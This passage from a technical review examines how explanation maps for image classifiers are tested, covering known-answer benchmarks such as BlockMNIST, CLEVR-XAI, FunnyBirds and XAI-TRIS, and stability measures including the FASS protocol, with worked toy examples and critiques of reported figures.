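*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the weight test under fidelity, its term for faithfulness. That classification is generous, because passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights, not that it correctly describes what the model does with them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient. Even a failure may not mean that the explanation is unfaithful, since the task or the trained lower layers could explain the result.

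The weight test, the label test and both revised versions give exactly the same result for a faithful map and for a copy with the sign of every value reversed. This is because reversing the maps from before and after randomisation leaves the correlations between them, their SSIM and their entropies unchanged. In the four-patch toy model, the reversed Shapley values of head, body, grass and caption are −2, −1, 0 and −3, so the useless grass ranks first and the caption last. A masking test distinguishes the two maps, with a deletion area of 0.25 for the original and 0.67, the worst possible, for the reversed one.

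## Tests on images where the right answer is known

In known-answer tests, researchers build images or models for which they know what the model uses, then check whether the map marks it. This avoids two problems with other tests. Randomisation tests cannot distinguish a faithful map from its negative, and masking tests cannot always separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of leaving a hole in the picture.

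### The data's answer and the model's answer

Someone who designs the images and labels knows which features predict the label, but not which of them the model uses. As in the earlier objection to ROAR, if every dog photograph in a training set has a caption and no other photograph does, a network could reach full accuracy using either the dog or the caption. One therefore cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a map that marks only the dog is right.

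One way to close this gap is to make a single feature the only usable cue. If nothing else in the images is related to the label, a network that does better than chance must use that feature. But high accuracy doesn't prove that the network ignores everything else, since the network could respond to a useless pattern without making more mistakes.

The other way is to change the feature, run the model again and measure how its output changes. This works even when several features predict the label, as long as the changed images still resemble the model's training images.

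### Images with one informative region

BlockMNIST is a dataset of images in which only one region indicates the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built it for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* after a variant of ROAR gave a strange result. When they kept less than about 40% of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, networks retrained on the pixels with the largest gradients did worse than networks retrained on those with the smallest. Because retraining tests a different network from the original, they wanted images where the right answer was known.

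Each BlockMNIST image stacks two squares of 28 × 28 pixels in random order. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other always contains the same pattern, a box with two diagonals. An 18-layer ResNet and a small fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Occlusion marked the pattern as well as the digit. On the ResNet, relevance propagation sometimes marked only the pattern.

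Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In half of the other images, the digit appears in the figure's position, so the network has to be sensitive to both positions. When they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, the gradient maps marked only the digit. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, also removed the leakage from the gradient maps.

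They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. Suppose an input has ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 depending on the class. A network can solve this by adding up the first five numbers. Its gradient is 1 for all five, including the four that are zero in this input, and 0 for the other five. The gradient correctly predicts what would happen if one of the zeros changed, but it doesn't show which number produced this output.

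Leakage may not explain every map that marks the figure. Occlusion measures how the score changes when part of the image is covered, so where its maps marked the figure, covering small pieces of the figure must have changed the score. BlockMNIST's known answer is about the label, but most attribution maps explain a score. Blanking out the whole figure hardly ever changed the label, though the score can change a good deal while the label stays the same.

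CLEVR-XAI requires more selective maps, because each image contains several objects and a question determines which one matters. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes with 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface. They wrote 39,761 simple questions about a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 complex ones. Their model was a Relation Network, which combines a small convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

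They used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-valued pixels as the object contains and reports how many lie on it. These are the averages for correctly answered simple questions:

| Method | Mass on the target object | Top pixels on the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
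| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column has the most certain answer, because the plain background contains nothing useful except perhaps shadows, which Arras and colleagues acknowledge. The first two columns also assume that the network doesn't use the other objects. It may use them, since it has to pick out the cyan sphere from among them, and Arras and colleagues did not alter any images to check. They repeated the test with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object itself. Relevance propagation scored 0.87, and the scores of the other leading methods also changed little. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the network still had to find the object first and may have used the others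 to do so.

The scores are also biased upward, because Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method using the same questions on which they reported results. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline and 0.27 with black. Grad-CAM did poorly partly because its maps are coarse. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on large objects.

Guided Backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test in 2018 and Grad-CAM passed it, but here Guided Backpropagation ranks above Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is too far removed from the actual prediction. Their results give Guided Backpropagation some support. A map that only traced edges would spread over all the objects, so if the objects were equally large, between a tenth and a third of its on-object mass would fall on the target. Guided Backpropagation puts about 80%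 of its on-object mass there (0.58 of 0.72), so its maps must depend on the question.

CLEVR-XAI provides less evidence about whether some relevance rules lose information from the later layers. The version of relevance propagation that did best uses such a rule, and Arras and colleagues saw no sign of harm. But the proof concerns whether the map changes with the class being explained, and CLEVR-XAI does not compare maps for two different answers to the same question. It always explains the answer that the model gave, and it changes the question instead, which also changes the activations that the rule uses.

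### Removing parts of a bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains rendered images of 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are used, so a model rarely needs all five parts to identify a species. With 50 species drawn at random, the beak, tail and wings are enough to identify about 80% of them. We can't infer from the data alone which parts a given model uses, so the researchers measured this by changing the images.

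To measure how much a part mattered to the model's prediction, Hesse and colleagues rendered the same scene without that part and recorded how far the class logit fell. Their 50,000 training images included birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak was not new to the model. During training, every species that still matched an incomplete bird counted as correct. This removes the main objection to masking tests, which is that masked images are unfamiliar to the model, but the test works only for models trained on images with missing parts.

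They tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The methods that work on any model ran on VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For attribution maps, they added up the values within each part and compared the totals with the measured falls:

$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the part totals and the falls for image n, so a random map should score 0.5 on average. In the four-patch toy model, the Shapley map would score 0.97 and the hand-drawn dog map 0.55.

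The dataset also allows other checks. Keeping only the parts that a map marks as important should leave the prediction unchanged, and removing those parts should change it. The map should also leave out any part or background object whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

A further check uses two rival species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each rival should give more weight to the pair that rival shares with the bird. Hesse and colleagues include only images where removing the parts confirms that the model also relies more on that pair for that rival. Attention rollout cannot pass this check because it produces the same map for every class.

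Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any model. BagNet, a network built to be interpretable that classifies small patches separately, had the highest overall score of all 24 combinations. A form of relevance propagation designed for transformers came second when used on the transformer. Grad-CAM and gradient × input seemed to work better on convolutional networks than on the transformer. The ranking of the methods changed from one model to another, so it is risky to choose a method for CLIP based on results from ResNet-50.

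All the methods scored poorly on SD. They tended to find the important parts but did not reliably measure how important each one was. The reference values may explain some of this, since they come from removing one part at a time, which misses duplicated evidence, as in SaCo. If the tail alone or the wings alone are enough for a model, a Shapley map would divide the credit between them and score lower, even though that division is reasonable.

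### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable, such as the glare-only pixel in the earlier example, helps a model without being related to the label. Let the signal $s$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the glare $n$ vary independently of $s$. The pixels are $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, and the model $f = x_1 - x_2 = s$ is always right.

For an image with s = 1 and n = 3, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline assigns 4 to the first pixel and −3 to the second. With n = 9, it assigns 10 and −9. The importance of the second pixel, which looks useless, grows without limit as the glare gets brighter. Integrated Gradients and other methods mark this pixel because the output does depend on it. Setting it to zero when n = 3 changes the output from 1 to 4.

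Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested how much this matters in images of 64 × 64 pixels. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, known as tetrominoes, on noisy backgrounds. They set four classification problems, each with 40,000 images per type of background:

- In the linear problem, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
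- The multiplicative problem uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the rigid problem, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, each either bright or dark, and the class depends on whether they match.

The background was white noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a model can then use background pixels to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract it. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, required at least 80% accuracy, and compared sixteen explanation methods. One of their scores is the share of the map's total that falls on the shapes, like mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. Another is one minus the average distance the map's values would have to move to match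 the correct map, divided by the largest distance between two pixels. This score penalizes near misses only slightly, since an average distance of 9 pixels still gives 0.90.

The methods usually scored worse on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise, as expected if they mark suppressors. Results varied so much across problems and models that Clark and colleagues named no best method. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods on the rigid and XOR problems, even though it doesn't use the model. One likely reason is that the shapes have sharper edges than the smoothed noise around them. Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the rigid problem, where the shapes stand out strongly.

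In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues use the data to define the right answer, counting a pixel as important only if it is related to the label, either statistically or by construction. By that standard, the second pixel in the glare example, $x_2$, should get an importance of zero. An explanation called the activation pattern gives it zero because it computes the covariance of each pixel with the model's output, which is the variance of s for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$. Clark and colleagues report that activation patterns gave the best explanations in an earlier linear study.

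This pattern correctly shows where the signal is, but it does not describe what the model does, because it does not show that covering the second pixel would change the output. An unfaithful map would therefore get a perfect score on this problem. Clark and colleagues reply that people often expect an explanation to mark features that are actually related to the outcome. Still, the white-noise images are the better part of the benchmark for judging faithfulness, since they contain no suppressors by design.

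Researchers still use the benchmark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies it alongside a set of brain scans with artificial lesions. It chooses each method's settings on separate validation images, which avoids the upward bias in the CLEVR-XAI scores.

### Photographs put together from other photographs

The right explanation for an ordinary photograph is rarely known, because the classifier may have relied on the background instead of the object. Combining several photographs into one image gives more control.

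The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, arranges photographs of different classes in a grid. One then explains the score for one of the classes and measures how much of the positive attribution falls in the matching cell:

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } c} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

$A^+(p)$ is the map's value at pixel p, with negative values set to zero. In a 2 × 2 grid, a uniform map scores 0.25. Marking the centre of every image doesn't raise a map's score, although it can in a pointing game on single photographs. But Hesse and colleagues point out that the grid is unlike the images most classifiers were trained on. The answer assumed to be correct may also be wrong, because the photograph of a cat may contain a lawn that raises the score for "dog".

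Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed this doubt in 2022 by changing the model. They connected each class score to only one cell of the grid, so the other cells could not affect it. Plain gradients and Occlusion then give the other cells exactly zero. Grad-CAM may not, because it averages the gradient over all positions and applies the resulting weight everywhere. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1 in the dog's cell, and an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0 in another cell. The average gradient is 0.5, so the Grad-CAM values are 2 and 3, and 60% of the map falls on a cell that has no influence on the score. This is a clear failure of faithfulness, regardless of how the model was trained. In their comparison of benchmarks, Nishankar and colleagues list this study as covering only convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, one would also have to block attention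 between the cells.

Yang and Kim built their 2019 BAM dataset by pasting objects, such as dogs, into photographs of scenes, such as bamboo forests, so each image has an object label and a scene label. They trained one classifier on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images. The dog determines the object label but is irrelevant to the scene label, so a good explanation method should give the dog more importance for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. The scene classifier can still use the dog to some extent, as long as the object classifier relies on it more. According to Shah and colleagues, Yang and Kim found that several popular methods were more likely than the plain gradient to mark irrelevant features as important.

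### Planted cues in real photographs

If test designers add a cue to real photographs, the original content usually still predicts the label. In 2022, Zhou and co-authors addressed this by reassigning some labels at random, which weakened the link between the original content and the label. They then added a visible change, such as a watermark, that matched the new labels.

One can work out what a model's accuracy then proves. With two equally common classes, suppose a coin flip replaces the labels of a share r of the images. Half of these keep their old label by chance, so a model that ignores the watermark can be right on at most 1 − r/2 of the images. If a model has accuracy a, removing the watermarks must change its answer on at least a share

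$$a - \left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)$$

of them. With r = 0.6 and an accuracy of 95%, the watermark decides the answer for at least 25% of the images. If all the labels are random, the share is at least 45%. Accuracy alone proves this, whatever the architecture. Zhou and co-authors found several deficiencies in the attribution maps they tested on such models, and recommended that new methods face tests of this kind before anyone deploys them.

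In these tests, the evaluator knows which cue to look for in the map, but someone checking a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo and co-authors studied the latter situation, also in 2022. They trained models on medical scans and dog photographs with planted cues, including a text tag, a stripe and a blurred background, and verified that the models relied on them. They then tested attribution maps, concept-based explanations and methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction.

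All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know the cue beforehand, and they did worst with cues that are hard to see, such as the blur. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

These failures have different causes. In the toy model, the score is f = 3C + H + 2HB, where C is the caption, H the head and B the body. On a photograph without a caption, removing the head, body and grass lowers the score by 3, 2 and 0. A model that ignores captions, with the score H + 2HB, gives the same values. No faithful map of such a photograph can reveal the first model's reliance on captions, because there is no caption for it to use. The remedy is to look at more varied images, preferably those that the model classifies with surprising confidence or gets wrong.

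The blur has no location of its own, so a map that marks the blurred background may be correct but looks the same whether the model used the blur or the grass. To test whether the model used the blur, one can sharpen the background and run the model again.

False alarms, by contrast, are failures of faithfulness, because the map marks something as important that the model ignores. They also make correct detections less useful. Suppose 10% of models rely on a tag, and a method flags 90% of those models and 30% of the others. Of 1,000 models, it flags 90 that rely on the tag and 270 that don't, so only one alarm in four is correct. Measuring only how often a method finds a planted cue would not reveal this problem.

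### Simple images and foundation models

Nishankar and colleagues call FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI toy datasets. The criticism has some merit, because a network trained only on cartoon birds may have little in common with CLIP. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts and found their results largely unchanged, which they attribute to the models learning to ignore these distractions. However, a pretrained model with frozen weights can't learn to ignore what a benchmark adds.

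The usual reply is that a method that fails on an easy case should not be trusted on a hard one. This argument is more convincing when the failure comes from the method's own formula than when it depends on the test. Grad-CAM's averaging can give importance to a disconnected region in large networks as well as small ones. By contrast, the black baseline that hurt Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI is a setting that users can change, and coarse maps do better on larger objects. BlockMNIST is an intermediate case, because feature leakage disappeared when Shah and colleagues trained the networks differently.

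Success on simple images is weaker evidence than failure. An edge filter did well on some XAI-TRIS problems without using any model, and FunnyBirds shows that an explanation method that ranks well on one architecture may not rank well on another. Known-answer tests are therefore more useful for ruling out methods than for choosing one for a foundation model.

Some of these designs extend to foundation models. *How to Probe* used the grid pointing game to compare classifiers trained on frozen, pretrained networks. For DINOv2, one could follow Zhou and co-authors by planting a watermark, randomising the labels and training only the probe. Accuracy clearly above chance on new images would show that the probe's output depends on the watermark. If accuracy stayed at chance, the frozen features would probably contain too little information about the watermark for a linear probe to use, and the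 setup could not be used to test explanations.

CLIP can be tested this way without any training. Goh and co-authors at OpenAI showed in 2021 that sticking a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple can make CLIP classify it as an iPod. A tester can photograph the apple with and without the label, confirm that the label changes the difference between the "iPod" and "apple" similarities, and check whether a map of that difference marks the label. Both pictures are real photographs, so neither contains an artificial hole. The same procedure works for a vision-language model that answers questions in words, if the map explains the probability of the model's answer.

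In a vision transformer, self-attention may have moved a watermark's information to other tokens by the last layer. A map computed from the last layer's tokens can therefore miss the watermark and still be accurate for that layer.

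## Measuring stability

In the iPod test, the tester changes something that matters and expects the map to follow. Stability tests change something that should not matter and measure how far the map moves. Four things can change, and a method can be stable under one and unstable under another:

- the image, by a small amount such as faint noise
- the image, by an ordinary transformation such as a flip, a rotation or JPEG compression
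- the random numbers that the explanation method draws
- the model, when someone trains it again

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani and co-authors showed in 2019 that changes too small to see can drastically alter a network's explanation map while the predicted label stays the same, as Jiao, Chen and colleagues recall in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026). This means that people can also alter maps deliberately. Kindermans and co-authors had already raised similar doubts in 2017, using shifted digit images in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*.

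Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the first formal measure in 2018. Let e(x) be the map for image x and δ a small change no larger than r. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \frac{\|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with infidelity, leaves out the division:

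$$S(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\|$$

A low score means the map is stable. In practice, software tries a few dozen random changes to the image and keeps the largest score. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a few dozen random changes will rarely include the one that alters the map most, and the estimate is usually too low.

In the four-patch toy model, suppose each patch can fade gradually from 1 to 0, with f = 3C + H + 2HB as before. If the caption fades from 1 to 0.9, its Integrated Gradients value falls from 3 to 2.7, which is 3 times the change in the caption. The gradient map does not change, because the slope for the caption is 3 however faint the caption is. Over all very small changes to the full image, the Lipschitz constant is 3 for Integrated Gradients and 2 for the gradient. Integrated Gradients looks less stable here only because its values correctly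 reflect the smaller contribution of a fainter caption.

Both measures also depend on units, since doubling every value in a map doubles its score. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use percentage changes in the map:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|_p}{\max(D,\ \varepsilon)}$$

The maximum runs over slightly changed images x′ with the same predicted class. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and D can be one of three distances:

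| Measure | D |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability (RIS) | Percentage change in the image, $\lVert (x-x')/x \rVert_p$ |
| Relative representation stability (RRS) | Percentage change in an internal representation, $\lVert (\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}(x'))/\mathcal{L}(x) \rVert_p$ |
| Relative output stability (ROS) | Change in the logits, $\lVert h(x)-h(x') \rVert_p$ |

Lower values are again better. For DINOv2, the final class token would be a natural choice of representation. In the fading-caption example, only one patch of the Integrated Gradients map changes, by 10%, while the image changes by 10% and the score falls by 0.3. If we leave out the grass, whose percentage change would be 0/0, RIS is 1 and ROS is 0.33.

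These formulas give too much weight to patches with values close to zero, which make up most of a typical map. A patch whose value rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, and it will outweigh an important patch that changes by 10%. ROS also depends on the scale of the logits, because its denominator is not a percentage. It is therefore better suited to comparing methods on one model than to comparing models.

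The three measures are part of *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for tabular data. In its tests with logistic regression models, Integrated Gradients had average log scores of 1.95 for RIS and 1.86 for ROS, while SmoothGrad, SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and LIME scored between roughly 10 and 15, the same range as random maps. This result is strange because *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, by largely the same people, had ranked SmoothGrad the most stable of the methods it tested on RRS and ROS. SmoothGrad's explanations in OpenXAI also agreed perfectly, or almost perfectly, with the known weights of the logistic models.

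Sampling noise is a likely reason for a very high ratio of map change to input change. SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME draw new random numbers for every map. If fresh draws alter a map by 1% and the tester changes the input by 0.001%, the ratio is about 1,000, however smooth the method is otherwise. Such a score doesn't measure how the map responds to the input. Testers can avoid the problem by using the same random numbers for both maps and measuring sampling noise separately.

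### When the map should change

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes two definitions of stability from earlier work. The first requires similar explanations for similar inputs. The second requires the explanation to change little only when the features that vary are unimportant. The second is closer to what users want, but applying it requires knowing which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

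The toy model shows why the first definition is not enough. When the caption fades to 0.2, the model still ranks dog above the rival class wolf, although the probability of dog drops from 95% to 65%. In the Integrated Gradients map, the caption's value falls from 3 to 0.6 while the head's stays at 2, so the peak moves from the caption to the head. Any stability measure would penalize the map for this change, but the map is right because the model now gets most of its dog score from the head.

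If the predicted label changes, comparing the two maps makes even less sense, because they explain different answers. The same-prediction filter therefore discards every pair of images with different predicted classes. A stricter filter would also discard pairs where the confidence changes a lot, including the pair with the faded caption. But no filter on outputs can guarantee that the reasons for both predictions are the same. For example, a picture with only the caption visible and a picture with only the dog's head and body visible both have a dog score of 3, but a faithful map marks the caption in the first and the dog in the second.

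Agarwal and colleagues also found, in a small trained network with two input features, that some slightly changed points kept their predicted class but had internal representations close to those of the other class. RRS accounts for this by dividing the change in the map by the change in the representation. However, it doesn't measure whether the map changed in the right way. If the representation changes a lot, the score can indicate stability even when the map's peak moves to an irrelevant patch.

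### Flipped, shifted and rotated images

If someone flips a photograph of a dog, the dog moves to the other side and a faithful map should move with it. This property is called equivariance. For a transformation t, it requires

$$e(t(x)) = t(e(x))$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) measures how closely an explanation map follows changes to the image. It takes the cosine similarity between the map for the transformed image and the transformed map for the original image, then averages this over many transformations. In one example, a clothing classifier gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but the map from GradientSHAP, a sampled relative of Integrated Gradients, did not change to match. A list of concepts has no position, so it should stay the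 same when the image is transformed.

A tester must therefore realign the maps before comparing them. Suppose the toy image is a row of patches in the order head, body, caption, grass, with Shapley values 2, 1, 3, 0. After a flip, the faithful map is 0, 3, 1, 2. The position-by-position correlation between the two maps is −0.6, but it rises to 1 if the tester flips the second map back. A useless map that always marks the leftmost patch has a correlation of 1 before realignment and −0.33 after it. Without realignment, a map that ignores the object would therefore appear more stable than one that follows it.

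Crabbé and van der Schaar restrict their definition to models whose output is exactly unchanged by the transformation, which usually excludes vision transformers. With 16-pixel patches, a 20-pixel shift moves the image by 1.25 patches, so every patch has new contents, and the position vectors do not move with the image. Some of the change in the map may therefore correctly reflect a change in the model's computation. Flips and shifts by whole patches make the cleanest tests, because realigning a patch-level map then needs no interpolation, which would blur it.

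The randomisation tests showed that cosine similarity can also be high between smooth maps that differ, so a tester needs a reference value, such as the similarity between maps of different photographs.

### FASS, step by step

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, combine several of these ideas in a protocol called FASS. They ran it on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, with three convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each image, the protocol works as follows:

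1. Change the image in one of five ways: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightness multiplied by 1.5, random noise or strong JPEG compression.
2. Discard the pair if the predicted class changes, and report the share of pairs that remain, called the retention rate.
3. Compute a map for each image with the same method.
4. Compare the two maps by structural similarity (SSIM), by rank correlation ρ rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2, and by the overlap of their 100 highest values.
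5. Average the three results.

The overlap is a Jaccard score, the number of values in both top-100 lists divided by the number in at least one of them. If the lists share s values, the score is s/(200 − s), so a score of 0.06 means that they share about 11. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Rank | Jaccard | Shared values in top 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | about 48 | 0.722 |
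| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | about 11 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | about 7 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | about 13 | 0.332 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report the same order on all three datasets. Keeping the three measures separate is a good idea because a method can preserve the broad layout of its map while the locations of its highest values change, as Integrated Gradients does here.

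The top 100 is a very small fraction of the 150,528 values, though. Each pixel has three values, so a single 16×16-pixel patch contains 768. LIME divides the image into about 100 segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so roughly 1,500 values tie for the highest, and the software's tie-breaking decides which 100 of them are included.

The rank column is also easy to misread. The printed averages are the plain means of the three columns, so the rank column must already contain rescaled values, unless the averages depart from the paper's own formula. If the values are rescaled, 0.5 corresponds to a random order, and the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients is a rank correlation of only 0.21, much weaker than the "moderate" agreement the paper describes.

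#### Problems with the ranking

The paper does not describe realigning the maps before comparing them. A 15° rotation shifts a point that is 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, which is more than the width of a patch, so even a perfectly equivariant map, one that rotates exactly with the image, would score lower without realignment. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes disturb maps more than noise does (an average score of 0.497 against 0.557), but part of that gap may be due to the misalignment. Misalignment also lowers the scores of coarse maps less than those of finely detailed ones, which favours Grad-CAM, the top-ranked method.

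For COCO, each network's final layer was replaced with a new 80-output layer that was not fine-tuned. The "predicted class" therefore comes from an untrained layer, and the maps explain arbitrary mixtures of features. These are the classifier-randomised models from the section on randomisation tests, and the stability of their maps is weak evidence about trained classifiers.

The retention rates in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* are inconsistent. The main paper gives the highest rate for each of the five changes across all models and datasets: 88.1%, 0.6%, 9.0%, 94.4% and 11.7%. These average about 41%, so no dataset's mean over the five changes can be higher, yet the paper gives ImageNet's mean as 63.3%. The supplement shows that this figure is the mean for rotation and noise alone. Over all five changes, ImageNet's mean is about 25%. The paper also reports that every condition kept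 at least 553 pairs, but the supplement gives rates below 0.1% for CIFAR-10, which amounts to fewer than ten pairs from its 10,000 test images.

Some of the reported rates are hard to believe. According to the supplement, ResNet-50 kept its prediction for fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet photographs after a 20-pixel shift, and the same was true after brightening or compression. When Jiao and colleagues shifted ImageNet photographs by cropping, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 72.6%, so it must have been right both times, and kept its prediction, on at least 53% of them. The shifts may differ in size, and FASS fills the empty border with zeros, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. On COCO, two unrelated predictions spread evenly over 80 outputs would agree 1.25% of the time, more than ten times the rate reported for several changes. A software fault seems more likely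 than networks this fragile. That weakens the paper's claim that up to 99% of pairs need filtering out, although the argument for filtering does not depend on that figure.

The scores are also inconsistent. On ImageNet, the text says Grad-CAM scored at least 0.790 on each of the four networks, but the table gives its mean as 0.722. On COCO, the supplement's figures put LIME slightly ahead of GradientSHAP (0.470 against 0.458), the reverse of the published order.

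If we keep only rotation and noise, where most conditions retain a substantial number of pairs, Grad-CAM ranks first in all 24 combinations of change, network and dataset in the supplement. For foundation models, the most informative single comparison is ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with noise, which needs no realignment and kept 73% of pairs. Grad-CAM scored 0.822 there, Integrated Gradients 0.768, GradientSHAP 0.626 and LIME 0.570. Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients is much smaller here than in the table above.

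This comparison may be hard to interpret because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied Grad-CAM to the transformer's final block. If they used the block's output, the patch tokens there receive no gradient, and it is unclear what the map shows. Stability on one architecture is also a poor guide to stability on another. Nishankar and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.19 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on a convolutional network and 17.2 on ViT-B/16.

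### Ordinary noise in medical images

In medicine, an unstable map could lead a doctor to examine the wrong part of a scan. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues fine-tuned eight networks on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans, then degraded the test images in ways that occur in practice. They compared maps using SSIM, straight-line distance (ℓ2) and their own agreement score. This score averages each map over 3 × 3 pixels, so that maps with peaks on neighbouring pixels still count as similar, then compares the maps as probability distributions.

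These are the results for a standard vision transformer on the skin images. The two methods are AttnLRP and LibraGrad, a gradient-based method for transformers:

| Change | Accuracy | Agreement: AttnLRP / LibraGrad | SSIM: AttnLRP / LibraGrad | ℓ2 distance: AttnLRP / LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Lower contrast | 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 5.4 / 36.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.42 | 11.7 / 71.2 |
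| Speckle noise | 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.45 | 11.8 / 69.4 |

LibraGrad is more stable when measured by agreement, while AttnLRP is more stable by the other two measures. The results for convolutional networks were similarly split between Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad. Repetto and colleagues sensibly conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the use. For example, a doctor who needs to know roughly where to look would care more about agreement than exact pixel values. The ℓ2 distance is the least useful for comparing methods, because it depends on how large and spread out each method's values are.

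The lower-contrast row is the best evidence of instability, since accuracy hardly changed. With JPEG compression and speckle noise, accuracy fell by 13 and 14 percentage points, so the model must have changed its answer on at least that share of the images. Repetto and colleagues do not describe limiting these tests to images whose prediction stayed the same, so some of the differences between maps may reflect different diagnoses.

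### Random sampling within the method

RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley values can give a different map each time they run on the same image and model. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite earlier work that found this for LIME. This kind of instability is the easiest to understand because it is ordinary sampling error.

In the toy model, RISE gives the caption a score of 4 and the head 3.5 when it uses every possible mask. With random masks, each mask's contribution to the difference between the two scores averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 3.7. After N masks, the standard error of the difference is 3.7/√N, so halving it takes four times as many masks. With 100 masks the standard error is 0.37, and the head scores higher than the caption in roughly one run in twelve. With 1,000 masks it is 0.12, and this practically never happens.

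To measure the variation between runs, one can run the method several times and report how much each patch's value varies or how often the top patch changes. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but hides the variation, because every run repeats the same random errors. Using more samples removes the variation but only brings the map closer to the method's own average, so RISE still gives the useless grass a value of 2.5 however many masks it uses.

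### Training the model again

According to Repetto and colleagues, a 2021 study by Arun and co-authors examined how consistent maps were across medical imaging models with the same architecture and with different architectures. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that the study found that maps from several gradient-based methods varied substantially when the models were retrained and located disease no better than chance.

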